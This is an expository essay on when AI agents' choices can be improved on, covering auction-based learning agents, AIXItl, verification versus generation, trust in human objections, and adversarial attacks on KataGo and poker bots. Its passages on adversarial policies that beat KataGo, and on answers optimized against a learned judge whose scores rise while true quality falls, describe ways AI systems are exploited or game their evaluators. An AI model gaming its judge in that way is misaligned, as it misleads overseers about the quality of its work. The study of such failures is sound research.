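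This is a form of instrumental efficiency. If an observer can name a better way to choose and say what each choice is worth, we can write that advice as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is in H and its promises are reliable, the agent will eventually earn at least as much as the observer said it could. H therefore serves as the nameable set, and if it includes every fast program, the agent eventually considers any idea that such a program can express. The auction needs only the reward for the action taken, whereas Lu, Roth and Shi's guarantee needed an outcome in each round that showed how well every action would have done.

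But the observer must get the promises right as well as the choices. The stallholder who always expected average sunhat sales ended up selling sunhats only on cloudy days. Similarly, a hypothesis that promises its average reward every day may win the auction only on days when its reward is below that average, and so run out of money, even if its rule is the best on the list. Another hypothesis can avoid this problem by recommending the same rule but making a separate promise for each kind of day. A list of all fast programs includes such a hypothesis if a fast program can tell the kinds of day apart.

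The BRIA criterion also doesn't penalize an agent for missing rewards it could never have collected. For example, a fully predictable agent might have to choose between taking 0.5 and opening a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5, and is empty if the program opens the box. No predictable policy can earn more than 0.5, and a BRIA learns to take the 0.5. Standard measures of regret would penalize that choice because the box held 1.

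When two BRIAs play a game against each other, the theory guarantees each only the payoff it could secure if the other tried to minimize that payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a pair of BRIAs can settle on cooperation, or on almost any other outcome that gives both more than their guaranteed minimum. In Oesterheld's experiments, with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. When both defect, an observer could name a better policy for the pair, even though neither agent could do better by changing its own behavior alone.

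### What the guarantee costs

The theorems describe only what happens in the limit, and the wait can be extremely long. With the paper's example allowance, a hypothesis in tenth place that starts with nothing would need about 6 × 10^25 rounds to save enough to outbid a reliable promise of 0.6. If allowances shrank like 1/√n instead, it would need only about 950 rounds. But the agent could then lose up to 0.033 per round to bad hypotheses over the first 10,000 rounds, instead of 0.0016. Oesterheld told Filan that handing out money faster brings in good hypotheses sooner but also funds more bad ones. Neither schedule helps much with a program 100 bits long, which is more than 10^30 places down a list ordered by length.

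The agent also has to carry out bad advice to learn that it is bad. Oesterheld pointed out that if you ignore advice to exercise more, you never learn whether it was right. A logical inductor can try out a new trader with a stake too small to move its prices, but an agent can't test an all-or-nothing action on a similarly small scale. If a hypothesis keeps promising a reward of 1 for something disastrous, a BRIA must keep doing it, though less and less often.

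The guarantee therefore gives no protection where one mistake is final. It is also of little use for a decision that comes up only once, such as where to build a first factory. To find the best nuclear plant design, as in Arbital's example, a sponsor would have to build a long series of reactors and repeatedly try every bad design that came with an impressive promise.

Finally, the agent pursues only the reward in the current round. Suppose it can take 0.6 in every round, or open a blue box that gives a reward of 1 now and makes every option worthless for the next 1,000 rounds. A BRIA learns to open the box whenever doing so gives the reward, because the promised 1 is higher than 0.6 and is always delivered. It averages about 0.001 instead of 0.6. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent's rewards only with those available in the rounds it actually faced, and opening the box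 made most of those rounds worthless.

### Auctions for longer plans

If the agent faces the same ten-step problem repeatedly, it can treat each ten-step plan as a single option and hold one auction per attempt. For situations that never start over, Oesterheld suggested that hypotheses could promise the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and that the agent could pay the winner gradually as those rewards arrive. Oesterheld thought this would probably work but had not analyzed it in detail. But a hypothesis with an excellent 100-step plan may lose control at step 50 to a bad hypothesis that is due for a test. The first hypothesis has to promise less to allow for this, so it may never win the auction for step 1.

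Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) tried another way of paying for long plans in *Economy of Minds*, building on an earlier design called the Hayek machine. Language model agents bid for the right to take the next step, and each winner pays its bid to the winner of the step before. Suppose a planner bids 0.3, an executor then bids 0.5, a verifier bids 0.8, and the finished answer earns a reward of 1. The planner gains 0.2, the executor 0.3 and the verifier 0.2, so the planner profits even though its step earned no reward by itself.

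The system gives every newcomer at least one trial by setting its bid just above the highest rival bid the first time it is eligible to act. It deletes agents that go bankrupt and replaces them with altered versions. A good agent that has bad luck at the start may therefore never get another chance, whereas a BRIA's allowance would keep bringing it back.

In tests on math problems, Qi and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and limited each agent to short outputs. The group solved 15.9% of the problems before training. After training, it solved 43.9% on average and 57.0% in its best run. The same model working alone without those limits solved 51.9%, which is better than the trained group's average.

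### Proof instead of trial

An agent could avoid trials altogether by accepting only promises that come with a proof. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes such an agent, AIXItl. It is a computable variant of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run. AIXI predicts the way Solomonoff's ideal predictor does and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward.

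AIXItl considers programs that are at most l bits long and use at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs a proposed action and an estimate w of the total future reward from its policy. Let V be the policy's actual expected future reward, using Solomonoff's weights for the possible environments. A program is valid if w ≤ V after every possible history, meaning that it never overestimates this reward.

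Before it acts, AIXItl checks every string of a chosen length as a possible proof and keeps only the programs it can prove valid. For each decision, it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest claim. It would have excluded Hypothesis B, which predicted 0.9 but yielded 0.2. Because claims cover all future reward up to a horizon, a program's claim for the blue box would also have to include the 1,000 worthless rounds.

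A proof of this kind shows what a policy is worth given Solomonoff's weights, which may be far from what it will actually earn. The agent can't use it to work out which of two identical doors hides the money. Hutter's optimality theorem similarly compares claimed values, not rewards received. It states that AIXItl always claims at least as high a value as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof of validity.

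With programs of up to 100 bits, AIXItl may have to run about 10^30 programs for every decision. Proofs are usually much longer than the programs they describe, and checking every 1,000-bit string would mean going through about 10^301 candidates before the first action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" as an approximation to AIXI. A simpler method is to run an algorithm whose answers get closer to AIXI's over time, and stop it when time runs out. Unlike AIXItl, this method converges to AIXI as the time limit grows. Hutter had expected AIXItl to converge "in some sense" as well.

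Hutter listed other weaknesses. AIXItl may switch programs between any two decisions, so each program must be able to continue a plan that another one started, which is awkward, like taking over someone else's chess game halfway through. Some valid programs have no proof of validity, or only a very long one. Others may choose well but be unable to justify a high claim in the time allowed. If one program can prove that its plan is worth 0.6, and another has a plan worth 0.8 but can prove only 0.3, AIXItl follows the first. An observer who has watched the second program succeed for years can then name a better policy, which is to follow that program.

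## Checking a claim that another plan is better

AIXItl acts on a claim about a policy only if the claim comes with a proof. People who disagree about a plan seldom have a proof, so someone has to judge between them. Judging between them is often harder than judging between forecasters.

Suppose one astronomer gives a 90% chance that a comet will be visible to the naked eye next spring, and another gives 60%. If it is visible, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.16. The judge has to look at the sky and do some arithmetic, but doesn't need to know any astronomy. One forecast from each is weak evidence about which astronomer is better, but the judge can score a hundred more the same way.

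To decide whether the paperclip maker should have built its factory beside the railway instead of the port, a judge has to estimate what the railway site would have produced. That takes knowledge of freight, wages and flood risk, which is much of what the paperclip maker needed to choose a site.

### Proofs, engines, trials and strategies

A better alternative is easiest to show when a computer can check it against exact rules. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis,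 and several separately written programs had checked the logic.

None of this required anyone to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported another set of successful checks, alongside a 265-page draft guide for human readers that reduces the result to thirteen statements it does not yet prove. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and it passed Rubinstein's checks too. Anyone who could run the checkers and count lines could now see that the new proof was less than 1/200 as long as the earlier one, and therefore better if the goal was a short proof.

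Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that checking is easy only after someone has specified what counts as correct. To prove that the railway factory would make more paperclips, someone would first have to describe the freight market, the workers and the weather precisely, and the proof would be only as reliable as that description.

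In chess and similar games, a much stronger program can compare the move a player made with the one an observer prefers. The person judging the claim has to trust the program but doesn't have to understand either move.

In other cases, a repeatable trial can sometimes show which plan is better, as it did in the Indian textile plants. The judge only has to count results, but may need a lot of them. If plan X works 50% of the time and plan Y works 55% of the time, the judge needs about 1,600 attempts at each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If Y works 51% of the time, the judge needs about 39,000 attempts at each.

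One-off strategies are the hardest to judge. Levy (2024) criticized the philosopher Alvin Goldman's proposal that nonexperts can use track records to choose between experts, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If your new brake pads work well, you know your mechanic can fit them, but you still don't know whether the old ones needed replacing. To find out, you would need to assign many drivers to mechanics at random.

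Nobody can rerun the COVID-19 pandemic without lockdowns, and experts often dispute even the effects of events that have happened. Levy cites an estimate that the 2008 recession caused more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in a recession. Even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure, a nonexpert has little hope of settling such a dispute by looking at the results.

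### Is checking usually easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Soccer fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. Leike also cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time about whether to accept it. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers were right.

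Leike acknowledged exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is yours. If a program might contain hidden malicious code, reviewers can't safely test it by running it, and rewriting the program from scratch may be easier than finding the malicious code.

Wentworth thinks people believe that checking a solution is easier than finding one because they generalize from a biased sample. They often have NP problems in mind, and NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. This is trivial to do, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

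A commenter replied that a checker doesn't have to handle every program. Someone who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth answered that this may not work against an opponent who is looking for a program that only seems fine. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss problems. The commenter agreed that hidden flaws can be hard to find, but thought they were usually easy to confirm once someone pointed them out. If Alice says a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can break in and show them. Wentworth was less optimistic, citing the unreliability of juries as evidence that people often can't tell which side has found a real flaw.

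The observer who prefers the railway site is in Alice's position but can't demonstrate that the site is better, because the agent builds only one factory. The exchange therefore gives more reason to trust objections to software than objections to strategies.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. If they are, people can delegate work that they couldn't do themselves. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position, that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. The evidence from language models is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that many methods for improving models assume that models check answers better than they produce them, but cites research in which the reverse seems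 to be true.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check solutions can also find them by testing candidates one at a time, so finding is harder only because of the effort of searching. If the check is only an approximate judgment, this method raises the expected quality of the result but guarantees nothing. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) calculates that if a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, choosing the candidate with the highest score achieves, on average, a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing with a perfect judge. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates, a judge with a correlation of 0.5 achieved 50.2% of that gain.

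This calculation assumes that nobody designed the candidates to please the judge. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also cites work in which Gao and colleagues optimized a model's answers against a fixed, learned judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell. A planner trained to produce convincing plans could similarly become harder to judge without getting better at planning.

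### Why AI may improve fastest where checking is easy

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely reflect quality, and the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five conditions. By contrast, proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

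Wei predicted a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at tasks that are easy to check. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this prediction. Wei also observed that AI had solved most proposed benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence. As Wei noted, tasks that are hard to check rarely become popular benchmarks, so benchmarks are a poor measure of how fast AI is improving at them.

If Wei is right, AI will tend to become efficient first at tasks where people could easily show that another answer was better. An excellent record on those tasks would be much weaker evidence that its one-off strategies are efficient, since those are harder to train and to check.

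### How far to trust an objection

An observer who can't settle a particular case can still ask how often similar objections have been right. Suppose 1% of an agent's choices are errors, and the observer flags half of the errors and 10% of the sound choices. Out of 10,000 choices, the observer flags 50 of the 100 errors and 990 of the 9,900 sound choices, so about 5% of the 1,040 flagged choices are errors.

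If 30% of the agent's choices are errors, the observer flags 1,500 errors and 700 sound choices, so about 68% of the flagged choices are errors. In general, if e is the share of choices that are errors, h the share of errors that the observer flags, and f the share of sound choices that the observer flags, then

P(error | flagged) = he / (he + f(1 − e)).

With h at 50% and f at 10%, this gives:

| Agent's error rate | Chance that a flagged choice is an error |
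|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 16.7% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% |

When the agent errs in fewer than one in six choices, the gap in skill is wide enough to doubt this observer's objection rather than the agent's choice.

Raising fewer false alarms helps more than catching more errors. If the agent's error rate is 1% and an observer catches every error but flags 10% of the sound choices, about 9% of the observer's flags are correct. If the observer catches half of the errors but flags only 1% of the sound choices, about 34% are correct.

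Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists caught 69.9% of cancers and correctly cleared 77.6% of cancer-free examinations. But fewer than two in 1,000 examinations involved cancer, so only 0.5% of the examinations they flagged did. An AI program found about as many cancers while flagging about a third as many examinations, so 1.5% of the examinations it flagged involved cancer.

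An objection can be useful even if it is probably wrong, just as a suspicious mammogram is a reason for more tests even when cancer is unlikely. Overruling the agent can also be worthwhile if its errors are harmful enough. If 5% of the choices an observer objects to are errors, always overruling the agent replaces 19 sound choices for each error corrected. This improves average results if correcting an error gains more than 19 times what replacing a sound choice loses. Because instrumental efficiency depends on average results, an agent can be right 95% of the time when the observer objects and still not be instrumentally efficient.

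The observer must also know what the agent is trying to achieve. If a navigation app chooses a slower route to avoid a toll, an observer who thinks its only goal is speed will wrongly claim that a faster route is better. One commenter on Arbital doubted that Google Maps has any definable goals that it pursues as well as possible. The 76,000-line proof improves on the 17-million-line one only if the goal includes brevity.

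### Records of past objections

Someone must sort the agent's errors from its sound choices before using the calculation. Economists did something similar for bail decisions made in an American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and judges could overrule it. Judges overruled it for 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and 54% of those it recommended detaining, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

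The economists couldn't know what detained defendants would have done if released, so they compared each judge's results with an estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their decisions to overrule it were no better than random.

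The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on things like drug abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges became less willing to release anyone after hearing an unrelated case about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. So the algorithm was efficient relative to most of the judges, but not all. The two groups had similar years of experience, so judges couldn't have used that to tell which group they were in.

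Other people seem to object more selectively. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used a computer's risk scores to screen calls to a child abuse hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the computer's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Their objections therefore contained information about the computer's mistakes.

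No comparable record exists for one-off strategies. Suppose an AI proposes a foolish-looking strategy for ending a war. One person says the strategy must be sound because the AI is so capable, while another says a capable AI would never have proposed it. The first assumes a low error rate and the second a high one, but neither has a count of past strategies that turned out to be mistakes. The argument for trusting the AI is circular if the only evidence that it is good at strategy is that people shouldn't trust their objections to its strategies.

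An AI that does well at everything people can check is probably better at strategy than one that doesn't, but nobody knows how much better, and the calculation is sensitive to the size of the difference. People could also ask the AI to forecast what will happen at each stage of its strategy, then score the forecasts. That would test its estimates, but not whether it had overlooked a better strategy.

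### How much depends on full efficiency

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano doubted that efficiency deserves so much attention. He thought that when AI becomes smarter than people in every way, the only fundamental change is in how hard it is for people to do anything useful. He argued that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting effects but necessary for almost none. As a first step, he was willing to assume an AI whose estimates are efficient relative to an average college graduate, and he said that many of his disagreements about safety came from this assumption.

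The reply conceded that arguments often assume more efficiency than they need, but called efficiency "extremely plausible" for an agent with enough cognitive power. It also argued that an AI that isn't efficient in any domain doesn't matter, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

The calculation supports Christiano's doubt about a threshold, because the trust an objection deserves falls gradually as the agent's error rate falls. Many arguments also require less than full efficiency. To reject the plot of *Age of Ultron*, we only have to assume that a dangerously capable AI would notice a flaw that much of the audience can see. It could still make other mistakes that somebody could name. But the claim that people could never improve on a superintelligence's plans does require full efficiency, including for one-off strategies, where nobody can measure it.

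## Tests in chess, Go and poker

Games remove most of the obstacles to judging a strategy. The rules define winning, and anyone can return to the same position and try another move. If people can improve on a superhuman program's moves, they can prove it in a game.

A long run of wins doesn't show that a program is instrumentally efficient or unexploitable, and some programs that win nearly all their games are neither. Instrumental efficiency requires that a program make no move a person could improve. A program is unexploitable if even an opponent who knew exactly how it plays could gain nothing from its habits.

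### Chess players with engines

Arbital illustrated efficiency with an amateur who, without a computer's help, could find no fault in a 2015 chess engine's play. Correspondence chess is a harder test because the observers have engines too. Players send each other moves over months or years, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines. A player who could tell when an engine's top-ranked move was wrong would have an advantage over an opponent who simply copied it.

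*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how this advantage faded. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Jon Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. Edwards later checked such old games with modern engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Edwards then won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

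Wins have since become even rarer. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) stated that 54% of the games in the 34th world championship final had finished by August 2026, 20 months after the final began, and that all were draws.

As a rough estimate, suppose the final has 17 players, the number the ICCF hopes to have in the next one, and each plays all the others once. That makes 136 games, of which about 73 have finished. If each game had a 4% chance of producing a winner, there would be only a 5% chance that all 73 were draws. So wins are probably rarer than one game in 25, unless the unfinished games are the ones where somebody has an advantage.

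The draws could mean that the players make almost no mistakes, since most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They could also mean that both players rely on similar engines and overlook the same chances, as one of Edwards's earlier games shows. In one position, a published guide listed only castling for White, and the engines of the time also preferred it because White would come out a pawn ahead. But Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending that White could win. If Edwards had trusted the engines, the game would probably have been drawn, and nobody would have known that White had missed a win.

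The draws therefore show that people with engines can rarely beat other people with engines. Engines may still have flaws that people correct, since the games could be drawn because both players correct them. A better test would be a match between an engine playing alone and a person using the same engine on the same computer.

Edwards thought people's main remaining hope was slow maneuvering in positions where the pawns are locked. Edwards's four-step plan against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final depended on luring one of Black's pawns forward. Getting the pawn to one square took dozens of moves. Edwards believed the next step would also work, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway.

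### Positions that engines misjudge

A fortress is a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break through, even with extra pieces. An engine that looks many moves ahead may find no way through but still count the extra pieces as a large advantage. A person can sometimes see that no plan will ever work.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game between two of the strongest engines, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, in which Leela was losing but built a fortress and drew. The paper reports that Stockfish rated the position at +7 in its own favor after examining 11 billion positions, and kept its rating above +3 for more than 100 moves. A rating of +3 corresponds to a more than 99% chance of winning.

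Anyone who recognized the fortress could have predicted that Stockfish's evaluation was too high, so the evaluation was not epistemically efficient relative to that person. But recognizing the fortress would not have let them name a better move, because no move could win once it was complete. If Leela's position had been lost earlier, Stockfish must have missed the win before then, and an observer would have had to see the fortress coming in time to name a move that prevented it.

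Other positions do involve a choice of move. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes puzzles that are hard for chess engines. In one, White can force checkmate, but Black has many ways to delay it. Most engines have difficulty calculating all the delays, while a person can see that none of them helps. In another, many engines fall into a trap, although careful play wins. These puzzles were selected for their difficulty, so they can't be used to estimate how often engines go wrong in ordinary games. Newer programs may do better, since the largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* recognized some patterns that leading engines had trouble with.

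### The ring that KataGo fails to save

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary practiced against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network to predict its replies. An early version won by luring KataGo into ending the game too soon. After the researchers blocked that trick and repeated the training, the new adversary found a different weakness.

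Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and its results against players on a public Go server put it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

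The adversary first places a small group of stones that looks certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds the group, forming a ring with its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, this took more than 100 moves. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and sometimes the estimate drops sharply only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

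Until the adversary played move 189 of that game (counting both players' moves), KataGo could have saved the ring and won easily. The researchers' Go expert thought that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. In many such positions, the defender can capture the small group inside the ring, which empties the points in the middle so that the ring is no longer short of liberties. The observer doesn't need to understand the rest of the board, because losing the ring loses the game.

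More search helps KataGo but does not always prevent losing moves. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which it had made a losing move with a million visits and reran the search with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The expert also learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on the public server. The expert won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

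People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before. Rings rarely form in normal games, so people who could easily have named the saving move almost never saw a position that needed it. They would have learned very little about how KataGo handles rings by looking for mistakes in its ordinary games.

Trades at a wrong price help correct it, but the adversary could beat the same copy of KataGo a thousand times without correcting KataGo's error. The developers therefore had to retrain the network.

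### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set a small share of its practice games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each.

Tseng and colleagues tried two defenses of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo to resist the current adversary, trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighborhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings.

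| Defense | KataGo-style program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
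| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. The last figure is high mainly because the transformer had relatively little training. Adapting an existing adversary to beat it took less compute than training the transformer.

The defenses made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of its games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. But most of the reliable attacks still used a ring, varied in ways that make little difference to a person, such as the shape of the stones inside it. The defended programs had learned to handle particular versions of the attack without learning the general rule.

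Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then can't take a stone back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. A person could avoid the loss by not offering the stones.

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders to resist known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggested that faster ways of finding attacks might eventually make a fully robust program possible.

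*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 of the original adversary's games, this network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The two networks learned from the same million human games, so the improvement probably came from the design. But nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network in this test, and Tseng and colleagues' results show that doing so can make a large difference.

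### Human robustness and instrumental efficiency

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently get a much better result by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer picks the moments when the person takes over, but the person gets no hints about what to play. The improvement must also be intentional, so a beginner who saves a group of stones by accident doesn't count.

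None of the defended programs met this standard. Tseng and colleagues judged that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time.

Human robustness is close to instrumental efficiency, because both depend on whether somebody can improve on the agent's choices by the agent's own goals, but an agent can meet one standard and not the other. Suppose an amateur who has never heard of the ring attack is watching KataGo play. The amateur may notice that the ring is in danger but trust KataGo, which has been right about nearly everything else. If asked to choose the next move, the amateur saves the ring and wins. KataGo therefore isn't human-robust, although the amateur might not have known when to overrule it.

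Someone who has read about the attack can name a better policy for KataGo, which is to play as usual but save any ring that an opponent is surrounding. If such attacks are likely, KataGo is not instrumentally efficient relative to this person. The extra rule makes almost no difference against opponents who never try the attack. Publishing the attack let more people name a better policy before anyone had changed the program.

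A program can also be human-robust without being instrumentally efficient. If a person could reliably win by one more point, or raise the chance of winning from 98% to 98.5%, the person would have a better policy than the program's, but improvements that small don't affect human robustness.

### How much a perfect opponent could win

In poker, researchers can sometimes measure a program's weaknesses without waiting for someone to find an attack. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average winnings would fall below the game's fair value against an opponent who knew the whole strategy and responded perfectly. The fair value is what a player wins on average when both sides play optimally.

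Rock paper scissors has a fair value of zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against an opponent who chooses at random, this player breaks even. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, gaining an average of a quarter of a point per round. The strategy's exploitability is therefore 0.25. Choosing all three moves equally often would reduce it to zero.

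In the form of poker that researchers study most, two players each receive two private cards and bet as up to five shared cards appear. One player starts each hand with a forced bet called the big blind, which is also a unit for measuring wins and losses. In limit hold'em, the rules fix the size of each bet. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues calculated a strategy for this game with an exploitability of just 0.000986 big blinds per hand. The calculation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers.

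To show how little that is, Bowling and colleagues imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically move the total by about 39,000, so the opponent would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore called the game essentially solved.

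No-limit hold'em, in which players can bet almost any amount, is far too large for this calculation. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) used a much simpler opponent called local best response. It starts by treating every pair of cards the program might hold as equally likely, and after each action it updates those chances using the program's strategy. It then picks the action that would be most profitable if there were no more betting after the program responds.

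Suppose the pot contains 100 chips, and this opponent would win 40% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is then worth 40 chips. If the opponent bets 100, the program will fold 60% of the time. When the program calls, the opponent will win only 30% of the time, because the program calls with its better hands. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100), or 56 chips, so the opponent bets.

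This method beat every competition program that Lisý and Bowling tested by more than three big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The programs included the second- and third-placed entries in the main 2016 computer poker competition. When the top three programs in that competition played one another, no match was decided by more than 0.024 big blinds per hand, so the results gave almost no sign of how vulnerable the programs were.

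Much of the weakness arose because the programs grouped similar hands together and played them the same way to make the game manageable, while the simple opponent kept track of the exact cards. Of the two 2016 programs, Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable. A program can therefore win a match even though a perfect opponent could win more from it than from the loser.

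*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) avoided this shortcut by calculating a strategy for each situation as it arose. It beat a group of professional players by an estimated 0.49 big blinds per hand, and the local best response method lost to it by more than 0.35. These results are encouraging but don't prove that DeepStack was hard to exploit. In another test, the same method lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to a program, even though a perfect opponent limited to the same few bet sizes could have won 0.09. When Lisý and Bowling allowed more bet sizes, the method won 2.4 per hand.

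Matches against an excellent player can also miss weaknesses. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), Provost, Ilenic and colleagues tested language models available in March 2026 against GTO Wizard AI, which they describe as close to unexploitable. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 0.16 big blinds per hand. But a move lowers the score only if it loses money against this opponent. GPT-5.3 reraised before the shared cards were dealt only when it held one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could have guessed its cards and folded. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it didn't exploit this habit.

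### An unexploitable player can still miss a better move

Choosing at random in rock paper scissors is unexploitable, but it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Anyone who notices the habit can name a better policy, which is to play paper. The limit hold'em strategy has the same limitation because it doesn't adapt to its opponent. If the opponent folds too often, an observer can suggest bluffing more. So although the strategy is almost impossible to exploit, it is not instrumentally efficient relative to that observer.

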